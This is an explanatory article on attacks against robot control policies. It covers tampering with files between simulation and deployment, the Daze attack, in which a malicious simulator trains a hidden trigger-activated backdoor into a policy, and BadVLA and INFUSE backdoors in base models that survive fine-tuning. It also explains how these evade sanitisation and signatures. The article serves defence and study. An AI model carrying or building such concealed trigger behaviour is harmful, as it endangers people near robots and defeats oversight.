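# Tampering with and substituting robot control policies between simulation training and deployment

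## How a policy travels from a simulator to a robot

A robot control policy is a function that turns a robot's observations, such as camera images and joint angles, into actions, such as target positions for its motors. The function is usually a neural network, and its numerical weights determine what it does. Engineers often train policies in a simulator, where they can train many virtual robots at once without damaging hardware, and then run the trained policy on a physical robot. Roboticists call this sim-to-real transfer.

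Between the simulator and the motors, a policy is a set of files. Developers copy, convert, shrink, upload and install these files, and anyone with access at one of those steps can alter the policy or replace it. Sometimes the robot then plainly malfunctions. An attacker can also add a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that stays inactive until a chosen trigger appears, such as an object in front of the camera or a phrase in an instruction. To defend against either, an engineer has to know what the files are, where they are stored and how much of the robot's behaviour each one controls.

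### Walking controllers and vision-language-action models

NVIDIA's *Deploying Policies in Isaac Sim*, a tutorial for the company's robot simulator, describes a small policy that controls walking in the Unitree H1 humanoid. The policy's network receives 69 numbers: the body's velocity and rotation, the direction of gravity, the commanded speed, the position and speed of 19 joints, and the network's previous output. It returns 19 numbers, one for each joint.

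A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a much larger policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. *StarVLA* (2026), an open-source codebase from the StarVLA Community, splits such a model into a backbone, which processes the images and text, and an action head, which turns the backbone's internal representation into movement commands. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) defines several types of action head. A direct-regression head computes a whole chunk of upcoming actions in a single pass. A discrete-token head generates the chunk one symbol at a time, much as a language model generates words. A flow-matching head starts from random noise and refines it into a chunk of actions over several passes; the flow-matching models in *What Makes an Efficient VLA?* (2026) use four. In *StarVLA*, all of these heads output normalised actions, which are numbers on a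 standard scale that other software must convert into physical units before a motor can use them.

### From checkpoint to motor

NVIDIA's *Training a Gear Insertion Policy and ROS Deployment* describes how to train a policy that makes a UR10e industrial arm push a gear onto a shaft. The policy trains in 256 simulated copies of the scene at once, and a run takes 12 to 24 hours. During the run, the training program saves checkpoints, which are files holding the policy's weights at that point, along with two text files. The file agent.yaml describes the network, and env.yaml describes the robot and its surroundings, including the simulator's time step, the stiffness of the joints, the starting pose, and the factors that scale inputs and outputs. These files are all stored on a training workstation or in cloud storage.

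A raw checkpoint usually contains more than a robot needs. mcobzarenco's *Bijou training checkpoints*, one developer's release of a VLA model for a hobbyist arm, contain the action head's weights, the optimiser's internal state for resuming training, and a configuration file with a table of normalisation statistics. A checkpoint may also be in the wrong format. The developer who posted *Issues deploying pretrained policies in Isaac Sim* on NVIDIA's forum had a checkpoint with separate entries for the policy, the optimiser and the value function (a training aid that estimates future reward), but the simulator's loader accepts only a self-contained program, so someone must convert the checkpoint first. The converted file has a different hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes.

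VLA developers commonly start from another organisation's base model and fine-tune it, training it further on data from their own robot. Physical Intelligence, which develops the π0 family of VLA models, publishes a codebase called openpi. The openpi document *Normalization statistics* explains that the statistics are stored alongside the checkpoint and that each fine-tuner must decide whether to reuse them or compute new ones. A finished policy may therefore combine weights from one company, data from a second and statistics from either.

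Robots often run C++ software while simulators use Python, so the next step is usually an export to ONNX, a file format that both can load. In LimX Dynamics' *TRON1 RL Training and Deployment Guide(Isaac Lab)*, one trained checkpoint for a legged robot becomes two files, encoder.onnx and policy.onnx. Bellicoso and Wollschläger point out in *Exploy* that most such exports contain only the network's structure and weights, not the code that assembles observations and processes actions. Exploy, their export tool from the RAI Institute, writes that code into the same file.

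NVIDIA's *Exporting Policies with LEAPP* serves a similar purpose and adds a check. The exporter replays data from a short run, five steps by default, and compares the exported model's outputs with the original's. This catches conversion bugs well but would miss a backdoor already in the checkpoint, because a faithful export copies the backdoor and the outputs still match. Some pipelines skip the export. The gear-insertion arm, for example, loads the checkpoint and its two text files as they are.

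Two further conversions make a policy fast or small enough for an onboard computer. Quantisation stores the weights with fewer bits. Compilation translates the network into code optimised for a particular chip. In NVIDIA's *Exporting to ONNX / TensorRT*, one script converts a checkpoint into an ONNX file, and a second converts that file into a TensorRT engine, the compiled form for NVIDIA's hardware. Either conversion can change the policy's behaviour, and comparing hashes cannot show that the converted file came from the checkpoint.

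The developer then packages the model with its settings. A copy of π0 on the model-sharing site Hugging Face consists of 14 GB of weights, a configuration file of about 2 kB, a preprocessor file of about the same size and a 574-byte postprocessor file. A robot's owner downloads such a package or receives it from the maker's update server.

Once the policy arrives, a computer copies the weights from disk into memory and starts a loop. Hugging Face's *Introduction to Processors* describes the steps for its robotics library, LeRobot: read the sensors, normalise the readings, run the neural network, convert its output back into physical units, and send the command. The computer may be on the robot, like the Jetson AGX Orin module that NVIDIA describes as a payload for Boston Dynamics' Spot, or in another room. openpi and OpenTau both let a server with a powerful graphics processor hold the weights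 while the robot sends observations over the network and receives actions, so there is no policy on the robot's own disk to inspect.

### Who can change the files

| Step | Files | Computer that holds them | Who can change them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Simulated scenes, training code, checkpoints, settings | Workstation or cloud cluster | Developers, cluster administrators, anyone with the storage keys |
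| Fine-tuning | Base weights, new data, normalisation statistics | The fine-tuner's training machine | The base model's publisher, data suppliers, the fine-tuner |
| Export, quantisation, compilation | ONNX file, compiled engine, metadata | Build machine or the robot's computer | Whoever runs the build or supplies the conversion tools |
| Packaging and delivery | Model file, configuration, processor files, software containers | Model repository or update server | Repository maintainers, update operators, anyone with their credentials |
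| Loading | Copies on disk and in memory, the software that runs the network | Robot's computer or policy server | Administrators of that machine, people with physical access to it |

In *Agentic Edge AI*, an analysis for the security company Trend Micro, Huq and Reyes find openings for attackers at every stage. Weak access controls on the storage for trained models let an intruder replace the weights before deployment, and debug ports left open on a finished device give full control to anyone with physical access. Huq and Reyes list possible attacks but do not count how often any of them occurs.

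Microsoft's *Threat Model* is more concrete because it audits one design, the Physical AI Toolchain, which is a template for training robot policies in the company's cloud. It lists 19 threats, ten of them still open. The only one rated critical is a file on the operator's workstation that contains storage keys and passwords in plain text, and the cloud storage holds both training data and checkpoints. The script that adds new users gives each one at least nine administrator-level roles. Private networking limits who can reach these systems from outside, and the template is not a running service. But if a team deployed it unchanged, many people could overwrite a checkpoint, and most of them would have no need to.

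### Why the weights alone do not fix behaviour

A check on the weights, however strict, covers only part of what moves the robot. In the H1 walking controller, the software around the network computes each joint's target like this:

target = default position + scale × action

The default position of the knee is 0.79 radians and the scale is 0.5. If the network outputs 0.4 for the knee, the target is 0.79 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.99 radians. If someone changes the scale to 1.0 in the settings file, the same weights still output 0.4 for the same observation, but the target becomes 1.19 radians, and the knee bends about 11 degrees further than it should. The other joints also overshoot, each in proportion to its own action, and the next observation comes from a robot already in the wrong pose.

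Other settings have comparable effects. NVIDIA shows an ANYmal quadruped falling over in simulation because its joint commands arrive in the wrong order, and an H1 moonwalking on tiptoe because one default ankle angle is wrong. A Spot robot also moves incorrectly when its controller is designed for 500 time steps a second but the simulator runs at 60.

For VLA models the most delicate setting is the record of normalisation statistics. Normalisation, as *Transferring Vision-Language-Action Models to Industry Applications* (2025) defines it, maps raw physical values such as joint positions into a standard range for training, and unnormalisation reverses the mapping when the robot runs. One common version uses two numbers for each dimension of movement, the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data:

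action = q01 + z × (q99 − q01)

Here z is the network's output. Using statistics from the wrong dataset shifts and scales every action. Anyone with both sets of statistics can compute the size of this change before the robot moves.

Tai (2026), in *Same Weights, Different Robot*, measured the effect of decoding a robot's actions with the wrong normalisation statistics. The tests used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark that scores robot-arm policies by their success rate on 40 tasks in four suites (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long). Tai converted recorded demonstrations to normalised actions and kept those that still succeeded when decoded with the right statistics. He then decoded the same actions with statistics from another suite, which an engineer might copy by mistake. Successes fell from 28 of 28 to 2 of 28 on Goal, and from 26 of 26 to none on Spatial. On Object, each of the four substitutes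 he tried reduced successes from 28 to zero. Shifting the Goal statistics a quarter of the way towards the wrong ones reduced successes from 28 to 17.

These are replays in a simulator, with no network choosing actions, so the robot could not detect a missed grasp and try again. Tai states that the numbers do not predict failure rates on hardware, where the effect could be smaller or larger. The replays do show that changing the statistics alone can turn success into failure, even when every normalised action stays the same.

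The statistics also take up little space. In one repository by the Hugging Face user HankLL, the unnormaliser file is 6.5 kB and the weights are 207 MB. Older LeRobot models kept normalisation inside the weights file, but LeRobot's *backward compatibility* page describes a migration script that moves it to a separate file. After migration, a hash of the weights file no longer covers the statistics.

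Approval and protection should therefore cover the exact set of files, including weights, configuration and normalisation statistics, that a team tested and released for use (the approved artefact). Tai proposes a manifest for it with fields including hashes of the checkpoint and the statistics, which statistics to select, the gripper convention, the control frequency, the camera orientation and the image preprocessing. Some of these fields describe the robot more than any file, and a hash of the package cannot confirm that a technician mounted the camera in the correct orientation.

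### Mix-ups, sim-to-real loss and tampering

Most robots that misbehave after deployment have not been attacked. In the Hugging Face thread *I would like to know the normalization parameters of the base model*, a user who wanted to run the π0.5 base model outside LeRobot could not find its normalization statistics, and asked whether those from a version fine-tuned on LIBERO would be good enough for testing. Tai tried a similar substitution. In another case, *Custom Quadruped Policy Works in IsaacLab but Fails in IsaacSim*, a developer rebuilt a network by hand around a file that contained only weights, and a robot that had walked well in training could only wiggle.

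Legitimate changes can look suspicious too. For the gear-insertion arm, NVIDIA raised the action scale from 0.025 to 0.0325 so that commands would be large enough to overcome friction in the joints. That is a 30 per cent increase in every movement, made for a good reason, and nothing in the number itself separates it from sabotage. (A comment in the tutorial's code glosses 0.025 as 2.5 degrees per step. In radians, the simulator's unit for joint angles, it is about 1.4 degrees.)

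A policy can perform worse on a robot than in simulation even when every file is intact. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the reality gap, the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the performance gap, the difference between one policy's expected scores in each. Simulators simplify friction and contact, treat flexible parts as rigid and rarely model the drop in a battery's voltage under load. Small software discrepancies, such as mismatched control rates or a missing filter, also degrade performance. Scores vary even within a simulator. One *ServoVLA LIBERO* checkpoint had success rates of 75.6, 79.15 and 69.25 per cent in three repeat evaluations with different random seeds. A drop of ten points is therefore weak evidence that someone has altered or replaced the policy.

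Tampering is deliberate, but intent can't be reliably determined from a file. A defender can compare the files in use with the approved artefact. If they match, and the copy in memory matches too, poor performance suggests sim-to-real loss or a hardware fault. If they differ, the cause may be an attacker or an engineer's mistake, and investigators need access logs and people's accounts of what happened to determine which. The comparison also can't detect tampering that took place before approval, because the approved copy would contain the same changes.

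### Three questions about a deployed policy

Checking a deployed policy requires separate answers to three questions: whether the file is the approved one, whether the approved file was made honestly, and whether the running policy behaves as it did when tested.

Comparing a file's hash with a reference hash shows whether its bytes match the approved file's, if the reference hash comes from somewhere the attacker could not also edit. A digital signature removes some of the difficulty of protecting that reference. The releasing team creates the signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who released the file and that it is unchanged. The check is exact and takes little compute, but it protects only the files that the team signed and only on machines that refuse to load anything else.

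A valid signature doesn't show that the approved file was made honestly. A malicious simulator can plant a backdoor during training, and the team will then unknowingly sign the backdoored policy. Testing before release may not reveal it. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, lists pretrained models, adapters (small add-on sets of weights), firmware and simulators among the components that robot makers take on trust from suppliers, and warns that poisoned fine-tuning and physical triggers can go undetected in ordinary evaluation. Evidence that a file was made honestly has to come from its history, for instance from a provenance record, which is a signed statement of how the file was made, from which inputs and by whom.

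A policy may not behave as it did in testing even if the stored file is unchanged, because memory can change after loading, the software can select the wrong statistics, and the robot itself wears out. Good behaviour also does not prove that the file is the approved one, because a backdoored substitute acts normally until its trigger appears. Researchers sometimes confuse checking a robot's behaviour with checking its policy file. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security for robots built on large pretrained models, gives as its example of supply-chain verification a method in which a second language model compares the robot's commands with the user's instruction and flags those that do not match. This method can stop a bad command from any source before the robot carries it out, but it does not identify which file is running or who made it.

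## Simulators that plant a backdoor during training

*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates an attack called Daze, in which a malicious simulator puts a backdoor into a policy while the victim's training code, reward function and computers all work as intended. The attacker never touches the policy file, because the victim trains the backdoor into the policy and then exports, tests and approves it.

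### Older attacks changed the rewards

In reinforcement learning, a policy learns by trial and error. The simulator supplies a state, the policy picks an action, and a reward function scores the result. Training then shifts the policy's weights towards actions that lead to a higher total score. The obvious way to plant a backdoor is to show the trigger occasionally during training and reward the policy for responding with the action the attacker wants.

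TrojDRL, a 2019 attack by Kiourti and colleagues, adds a fixed reward when the policy takes the attacker's chosen action in the presence of the trigger, and an equal penalty when it takes any other action. SleeperNets, from 2024, recalculates the altered reward each time to cancel the policy's expected future reward. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), changing the reward alone is often enough to train a backdoored agent.

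But unusually large rewards planted by an attacker are easy to detect. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, point out that every task has a natural range of rewards and that many training programs clip rewards to a narrow range. In the Atari game Q\*bert, where rewards run from 0 to 1, the SleeperNets and TrojDRL attacks produced values as high as 6 and as low as −5. A one-line check for out-of-range values catches both. When restricted to the normal range in the same game, SleeperNets succeeded 55.6 per cent of the time and TrojDRL 22.5 per cent.

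Their own attack, Q-Incept, stays within the range by falsifying the training record. Where the policy took a good action, it adds the trigger to the stored observation and replaces the action with the attacker's, so training attributes the good action's result to the attacker's action. Q-Incept reached 100 per cent on Q\*bert. However, the attacker has to edit the victim's training data during training, which often requires malware on the training machine.

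Simulators such as MuJoCo and PyBullet receive actions and return states, while the victim's own code calculates the rewards. A simulator's developer therefore has no direct access to the rewards and may not even know the victim's task, but does control how the simulated world responds. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes several earlier attacks that corrupt an environment's dynamics to push agents towards a chosen behaviour. Daze uses control of the dynamics to plant a behaviour that stays hidden until a trigger appears.

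### How Daze works

The victim wants to solve a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of such a task. It has a set of states, a set of actions and a reward function. It also has a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. A policy's return is the discounted sum of its rewards, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return from every state.

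Daze replaces this process with one that has the same actions and reward function but different transitions. The attacker chooses a trigger function, which adds the trigger to an ordinary state, for example by drawing a small shape into a camera image. The attacker also chooses a target action, which the policy should take whenever the trigger is present. Triggered states must never coincide with ordinary ones. During training, the simulator returns a triggered state in a small fraction of steps, called the poisoning rate.

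If the policy responds to the trigger with the target action, the simulator discards that action, removes the trigger and has the policy choose again from the same state. If the policy does anything else, the simulator replaces its actions with random ones for several steps, then returns control to the policy. Rathbun and colleagues call the agent "dazed" during those steps, and the simulator marks those observations too, for instance with noise.

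Gravity, friction and collisions work normally throughout. The simulator changes only the action that the simulated robot carries out, replacing the policy's choice with random movement when the policy ignores the trigger. Random movement performs the task badly, so the victim's own unmodified reward function penalizes the policy for ignoring the trigger.

The target action might be disastrous, such as accelerating into traffic. During training, though, the simulator intercepts the command when the policy issues it in response to the trigger, so the policy learns that it can choose the action without being penalized. On a physical robot, nothing intercepts the command, and the robot carries it out.

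A small example shows the incentive. Suppose a robot has four possible actions, one of which is right in each state. The right action earns 1 point, the others earn nothing, and γ is 0.9. Acting well for ever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 points, while a random action earns 0.25 on average. If ignoring the trigger leads to three random steps, the expected returns at a triggered state are:

obey = 10

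ignore = 0.25 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) + 0.729 × 10 ≈ 7.97

Obeying is worth about two points more, whatever the target action would do outside the simulator.

The figure of 10 comes from the mathematical version of the attack, in which obeying takes no time. In the working version the policy spends one step standing still, so obeying is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is still more than 7.97. But with a penalty of only one random step, ignoring the trigger would be worth 0.25 + 9 = 9.25, making it the better choice. The length of the penalty also mattered in the experiments. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, success rose from 40 per cent with the mildest penalty setting to 92 per cent with the setting used in the main tests. A simulator that disrupts training very little may therefore fail to plant a backdoor.

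### What the two theorems promise

Rathbun and colleagues prove two theorems about the altered process. First, every optimal policy takes the target action in every triggered state. Second, every policy that is optimal in the altered process is also optimal at the victim's original task in all ordinary states. The second follows from the first, because a policy that always obeys the trigger never has its actions replaced with random ones, and the task it faces the rest of the time is the original one. Perfect training would therefore produce a policy with both the backdoor and optimal performance in ordinary states.

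The proofs assume that acting at random is never part of an optimal policy. If random action were as good as any other, a policy could ignore the trigger without penalty. The printed formula is stronger. It requires that for any policy that does no better than chance in some state, another policy is strictly better in every state, which is impossible wherever the first policy already acts perfectly. The proofs use only the weaker assumption stated in words, which is reasonable for robots because most fall over or hit something when their motors receive random commands. Even this assumption technically fails if a robot must choose between two equally short routes. Rathbun and colleagues argue that the results still hold there, provided that the robot may later reach a state where acting at random is harmful, but their evidence is experimental.

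A larger gap lies between an optimal policy and the one that training finds. Q-Incept has similar theorems, yet it succeeded only 61.6 per cent of the time on a simulated motorway-merging task, because the working attack has to estimate quantities that the proof assumes are known. With better estimates it reached 93.4 per cent. Daze also sometimes performs worse than its theory predicts. Against DQN, an older training algorithm, its success rate averaged 74.1 per cent on the Atari game Breakout at a poisoning rate of 0.3 per cent, with wide variation between training runs. At the heaviest setting on Hopper, the average return without the trigger fell to 1,408, compared with 2,085 for an unpoisoned policy, although under the second theorem there should be no loss. For continuous actions, such as motor speeds, the theory guarantees only that the action lands within a chosen distance of the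 target. The theorems give a reason to expect the attack to work on untested tasks, but they can't be used to predict how well it will work.

### Results in simulation

The main experiments used three standard MuJoCo tasks: Half Cheetah (a two-legged runner), Hopper, and Reacher (a two-jointed arm). The researchers trained policies with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, and showed the trigger in 1 per cent of steps. The target action set every motor command to −1, which makes these robots fall over or stop. An action counted as a success if every component was within 0.2 of the target. They also measured benign return, the policy's score with no trigger present. All figures are averages over five training runs and 100 episodes.

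For comparison, the researchers adapted TrojDRL and SleeperNets to continuous actions. Both attacks need access to the victim's rewards, while Daze neither reads nor changes them. The table also includes two tasks, Intersection and Waiter, that the researchers built for physical robots, but all its numbers come from simulation.

| Task | Daze success | TrojDRL success | SleeperNets success | Benign return with Daze | Return of an unpoisoned policy |
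|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 92.4% | 20.3% | 3.3% | 1,627.8 | 1,736.3 |
| Hopper | 94.1% | 25.6% | 7.5% | 2,321.5 | 2,085.4 |
| Reacher | 98.5% | 65.5% | 0.0% | −5.1 | −5.4 |
| Intersection | 92.3% | 65.5% | 99.8% | 226.7 | 238.4 |
| Waiter | 93.2% | 5.4% | 74.5% | 392.7 | 441.3 |

Rathbun and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they write that Daze causes no drop in benign return on the MuJoCo tasks. The poisoned Half Cheetah policy scores 6 per cent lower than the unpoisoned one, while the poisoned Hopper policy scores 11 per cent higher. Both differences are about as large as the ordinary spread between training runs, so a tester who looked only at scores would have no reason to suspect either policy. On Waiter, the poisoned policy scores 11 per cent lower, which is harder to dismiss, but a team might still easily blame it on an unlucky run.

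The comparison with the older attacks needs more caution, because Rathbun and colleagues adapted those attacks to continuous actions themselves, and they suggest that reward poisoning may need better extensions to work there. On four Atari games, the kind of task the older attacks were designed for, SleeperNets reached 100 per cent every time and Daze between 97.6 and 99.9 per cent. SleeperNets also beat Daze on Intersection, but its benign return there fell to 158.6, a loss that a tester would probably notice. Overall, Daze does about as well as attacks with far more access, and much better on some tasks.

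The poisoning rate also understates how much Daze interferes, because it excludes the random steps. On Half Cheetah, these made up another 2 per cent of training, bringing the total to roughly 60,000 altered steps in a run of two million. On Hopper, they added only 0.3 per cent.

The trigger is a more serious limit. In the MuJoCo tests, Rathbun and colleagues used an artificial flag, an extra number attached to the state, to compare training methods without worrying about trigger design. No sensor on a real robot would produce this number. The tests show that a policy can learn the backdoor from altered transitions alone, but they don't show what could trigger it in a controller like the Unitree H1's, which receives joint readings and has no camera.

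Daze does not depend on PPO. With TD3, another training algorithm, it succeeded between 99.5 and 100 per cent of the time on the same three tasks. (The unpoisoned Hopper score in that comparison matches the PPO one exactly, down to the standard deviation, which looks like a copying error. The TD3 evidence that ordinary performance survives therefore rests on the other two tasks.)

### The Turtlebot and Fetch trials

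The trigger in the physical trials was a small plus-shaped object that a camera can see. Its position and size varied in simulation, and in the laboratory it was a piece of foam hung from the ceiling. In the Intersection task, a small wheeled robot called a Turtlebot2 must wait for a second Turtlebot to clear a crossing before driving across it. In the Waiter task, a Fetch robot carries a red ball on a plate to a table three metres away. Each policy takes a stack of eight low-resolution depth images and outputs two velocities.

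Without the foam, the Turtlebot waited and then crossed safely, but when the foam was present it drove into the other robot. In one video, the Turtlebot begins to stop, then continues forwards when the trigger comes into view. The Fetch robot normally moved slowly towards the table and kept the ball balanced. When the foam was present, it spun to the left, hit a wall and dropped the ball.

The figures of 92.3 and 93.2 per cent come from the simulated training phase, although the paper heads the columns for these two tasks "Real World Environments". The hardware evidence consists of the videos and of velocities recorded during two runs for each task, with and without the trigger. The recordings show a clear change. With the trigger, the Turtlebot almost never turned, and the Fetch robot turned almost exclusively left. Rathbun and colleagues don't report how many physical trials they ran or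 a success rate for them.

The researchers also made the laboratory closely resemble the simulator. The real and simulated spaces were nearly the same size, and flat walls hid the background. A busy warehouse would be a harder test of both the trigger and the policy. To the researchers' knowledge, this was the first time a reinforcement-learning backdoor had caused harmful behaviour in a physical robot. The demonstration shows that defenders cannot assume the gap between simulation and reality will always remove a backdoor.

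### Domain randomisation as cover

Roboticists use domain randomisation to deliberately vary features of a simulator, such as textures, lighting and sensor noise, during training so that the policy can cope with the differences it will meet on hardware. Some versions also perturb the robot's actions. Someone reading the code of such a simulator would therefore expect to find corrupted images and commands that the robot does not carry out exactly.

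The changes Daze makes to a simulator could pass for attempts to model faulty hardware. Rathbun and colleagues noticed that bright objects made their physical depth camera return zeros for parts of the image, so a simulator that blanks out patches of an image could be modelling that fault. Random movements could pass for training against unreliable motors. The changes are also easy to miss because a training run may use hundreds or thousands of simulated scenes at once, and nobody watches them all.

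This part of the paper relies on argument and illustrations. The researchers did not test how often reviewers or a detection program would miss Daze when it was hidden in a randomised simulator.

Daze's interference must depend on whether the policy took one particular action just after one particular pattern appeared, because that is how the policy learns the backdoor. Honest randomisation does not need to depend on this. A training log from a dishonest simulator will therefore show normal behaviour when the policy takes that action after the pattern, and disrupted behaviour when it takes any other. Rathbun and colleagues propose looking for such correlations, but they expect that many false alarms will be hard to avoid, since the defender knows neither the pattern nor the action. Early logs should be the most useful, because the policy is dazed less often as it learns to take the intended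 action.

A team could also replay logged actions in a second, independent simulator. If the first simulator had secretly replaced an action, the next state it recorded would not match the one the second simulator produced. Ordinary action noise also causes mismatches, so the comparison is cleanest with randomisation switched off, but that would also disable an attack hidden inside the randomisation code.

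### Defences against an untrusted simulator

Rathbun and colleagues' immediate advice is to use open-source or in-house simulators whose code the team can inspect, though they add that inspection is not infallible. It is still the most direct defence, because the attack consists of code that someone has to write and ship. Daze can sit in a thin layer between the training program and an unmodified physics engine, so even a careful review of the physics code alone would miss it. Inspection also helps only if the team runs the code it reviewed. If the team installs a prebuilt version or rents simulation from a cloud provider, it can learn little from the public source about what produced its training data.

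Other defences try to neutralise the trigger after training. State sanitisation, which Bharti and colleagues introduced in 2022, learns which patterns normally occur from a set of clean observations, then strips everything else from each new observation before the policy sees it. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato tested it against the Q-Incept attack on Q\*bert. With a simple trigger, it cut the attack's success rate to 18 per cent and kept the game score high. They then ran the sanitiser to see what it left of the trigger, and trained a policy to respond to that remnant. With this policy, at every sanitiser setting, either the backdoor still fired or the policy could no longer play.

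*Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) reports a simpler way to evade sanitisation in Breakout, using a trigger that resembles things the game normally shows. Sanitisation can also lower a policy's performance when there is no attack. In tests reported in *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), it reduced a policy's Breakout score from 445 to 212.

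The Daze paper dismisses a second defence, BIRD, on weaker evidence. BIRD tries to reconstruct the trigger and then fine-tunes the policy to remove the backdoor. Rathbun and colleagues cite the Q-Incept paper as having shown that evasive triggers easily break BIRD, but that paper tested only sanitisation and argued, without testing, that BIRD would fail too. Yu and colleagues later ran BIRD against an attack that, like Q-Incept, keeps rewards within their normal range. BIRD recovered about 64 per cent of the performance lost to the backdoor, so it was a weak defence but still partly effective.

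Rathbun and colleagues' stronger objection is that both methods need clean data, which a victim cannot get from a malicious simulator. This is true, but a robotics team can also collect clean observations from its own robot's camera. It may need only a few, since *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), a sanitisation method for radio-network controllers, remained fully effective with eight clean states. However, the method's guarantee assumes that the trigger lies outside the range of patterns found in normal states. Camera images are far more varied than radio measurements, so a trigger such as a piece of foam hanging from a ceiling could easily fall inside that range.

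More recent defences have the same problem with the environment. Yu and colleagues' detector and the one in *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) both monitor a running policy for departures from its normal behaviour, which they learn from clean runs. Yu and colleagues' single-agent tests used Atari games and did not include Daze.

*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) needs neither clean data nor access to the weights. It uses a simulator to search for inputs that make the policy's return collapse. Against Daze, this search would find no collapse in the attacker's simulator, because a policy that obeys the trigger loses no return there. To find the backdoor, the search would have to run in an independent simulator where the target action has its real consequences, and try an input close enough to the attacker's trigger.

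Retraining in an untampered simulator might also remove Daze, but Rathbun and colleagues did not test this. Yu and colleagues' results for TrojDRL backdoors suggest that it would be unreliable. In Breakout, retraining raised the score with the trigger present from 33 to 309, compared with 445 for the original policy in normal play. In Pong, it raised the score only from 2.1 to 3.0, compared with 16.9 in normal play.

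On present evidence, a team gains more by choosing and controlling its simulator than by trying to remove a backdoor from the policy afterwards. Training from scratch in a simulator that the team has reviewed and built itself removes the opportunity for Daze. Testing the finished policy in a second simulator, written by someone else, can make the backdoor's damage visible, but only if a test triggers it.

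### A valid signature on a backdoored policy

A team that trains in a simulator containing Daze will sign the backdoored weights as its own, and the robot will accept them because the signature is valid. Better protection of the signing key would not help, because the attacker doesn't need the key. A provenance record showing, truthfully, that the approved code trained the policy in a named simulator would not expose the backdoor either. But if someone later found Daze in one release of that simulator, the team could use the record to identify which policies to withdraw, provided it included the hash of the exact build and not just the simulator's name.

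The record also has to cover more than the simulator. *Fox in the Henhouse* describes an attack through third-party policies that take part in the victim's training. The attack uses only legitimate-looking interactions, with no access to rewards, and its success rate peaked above 90 per cent with 3 per cent of the data corrupted. The paper first appeared in 2025, which undercuts the Daze paper's description of its own attack as the only reward-free one. An attacker can also add a backdoor after an untampered training run. Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, did this to Atari policies without any of the training data, and one of their attacks evaded two leading defences.

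## Poisoned base models that survive fine-tuning

A robot maker that builds its own simulator can avoid Daze but still get a backdoor from the base model it downloads and fine-tunes. The attacker can be the model's publisher or anyone able to replace the file before the maker downloads it. This attacker controls the initial weights but never sees the maker's data and cannot change the finished policy, so the backdoor has to survive fine-tuning.

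There are good reasons to expect fine-tuning to remove a backdoor from a poisoned base model. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to reduce the model's error on demonstrations from the maker's own robot, and none of those demonstrations contains the trigger. Training therefore does nothing to maintain the hidden response, and each adjustment may disturb the weights that produce it. But clean demonstrations don't teach the model to ignore the trigger either, so whether the backdoor survives depends largely on how far fine-tuning moves those weights.

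### How much of BadVLA survives

*BadVLA* (2025) describes an attack for cases where a customer pays another company to train a model. In the first of two stages, the attacker trains only the part of the model that processes camera images. This training keeps the features of ordinary images (the internal numbers that represent them) close to the original model's and pushes the features of images containing the trigger far away. The cosine similarity between triggered and ordinary features fell from 0.98 to 0.21, where 1 means that they point in the same direction.

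The second stage freezes the image-processing part and trains the rest of the model on clean demonstrations. The rest learns to act well on ordinary features but is never trained on the displaced ones. When the trigger appears after deployment, the arm starts normally, then drifts off course and misses its grasp. The attacker can make the task fail but can't choose what the robot does instead.

*BadVLA* measures this with an attack success rate that later papers also use:

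attack success = (1 − T_attacked ÷ T_clean) × (N_attacked ÷ N_clean)

T and N are the shares of tasks that a model completes with and without the trigger in the scene, respectively. "Clean" refers to a normal model and "attacked" to the one with the backdoor. The first factor is the fraction of normal success that the trigger destroys. The second lowers the score if the attack has also damaged ordinary performance, and the score is capped at 100 per cent. In simulation on OpenVLA, a widely used open model, BadVLA averaged between 96.1 and 98.3 per cent for three triggers: a block of pixels, a red mug and a red stick.

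*BadVLA* concludes that the backdoor also survives fine-tuning. After a model backdoored on one LIBERO suite was trained further on each of the other three, attack success on the new suites was between 71.2 and 100 per cent. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) found much lower attack success in *Inject Once Survive Later*. They planted a BadVLA backdoor in an OpenVLA base model, fine-tuned the model on clean data, and measured an average attack success of 31.7 per cent across the four suites. The model completed 87.1 per cent of tasks without the trigger and 62.2 per cent with it, so fine-tuning had weakened the backdoor without removing it.

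The two experiments may have fine-tuned different parts of the model. BadVLA's second stage freezes the image-processing layer that carries the backdoor, and the paper does not state whether the later fine-tuning unfroze it. A customer who doesn't know about the backdoor has no reason to freeze that layer. Zhou and colleagues object that BadVLA assumes an attacker who can influence the user's fine-tuning.

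They were also measuring a rival to their own attack. BadVLA's results seem to depend heavily on the set-up. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (Syeda and Elmahallawy, 2026) reproduced BadVLA on a smaller model with no later fine-tuning, and the attack succeeded 38 per cent of the time on one dataset and 82 per cent on another.

### Where INFUSE puts the backdoor

In INFUSE, an attack by Zhou and colleagues, the attacker first identifies the parts of a model that fine-tuning leaves almost unchanged, then confines the backdoor to those parts. The attack needs no access to the robot, unlike FlipVLA, which corrupts weights in memory after loading.

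To find the modules that fine-tuning changes least, the researchers fine-tuned a model on several tasks and measured the average change in each module's weights. They then repeated the calculation, giving more importance to weights that strongly affect the model's error. They also compared each module's internal activity on the same inputs before and after fine-tuning. The vision backbone, the projector that passes image features onwards, and the language model all changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the action head and the module that feeds in joint readings. A plausible reason is that a base model can already recognise a cup and parse an instruction, while the action head has to fit a particular robot and its tasks.

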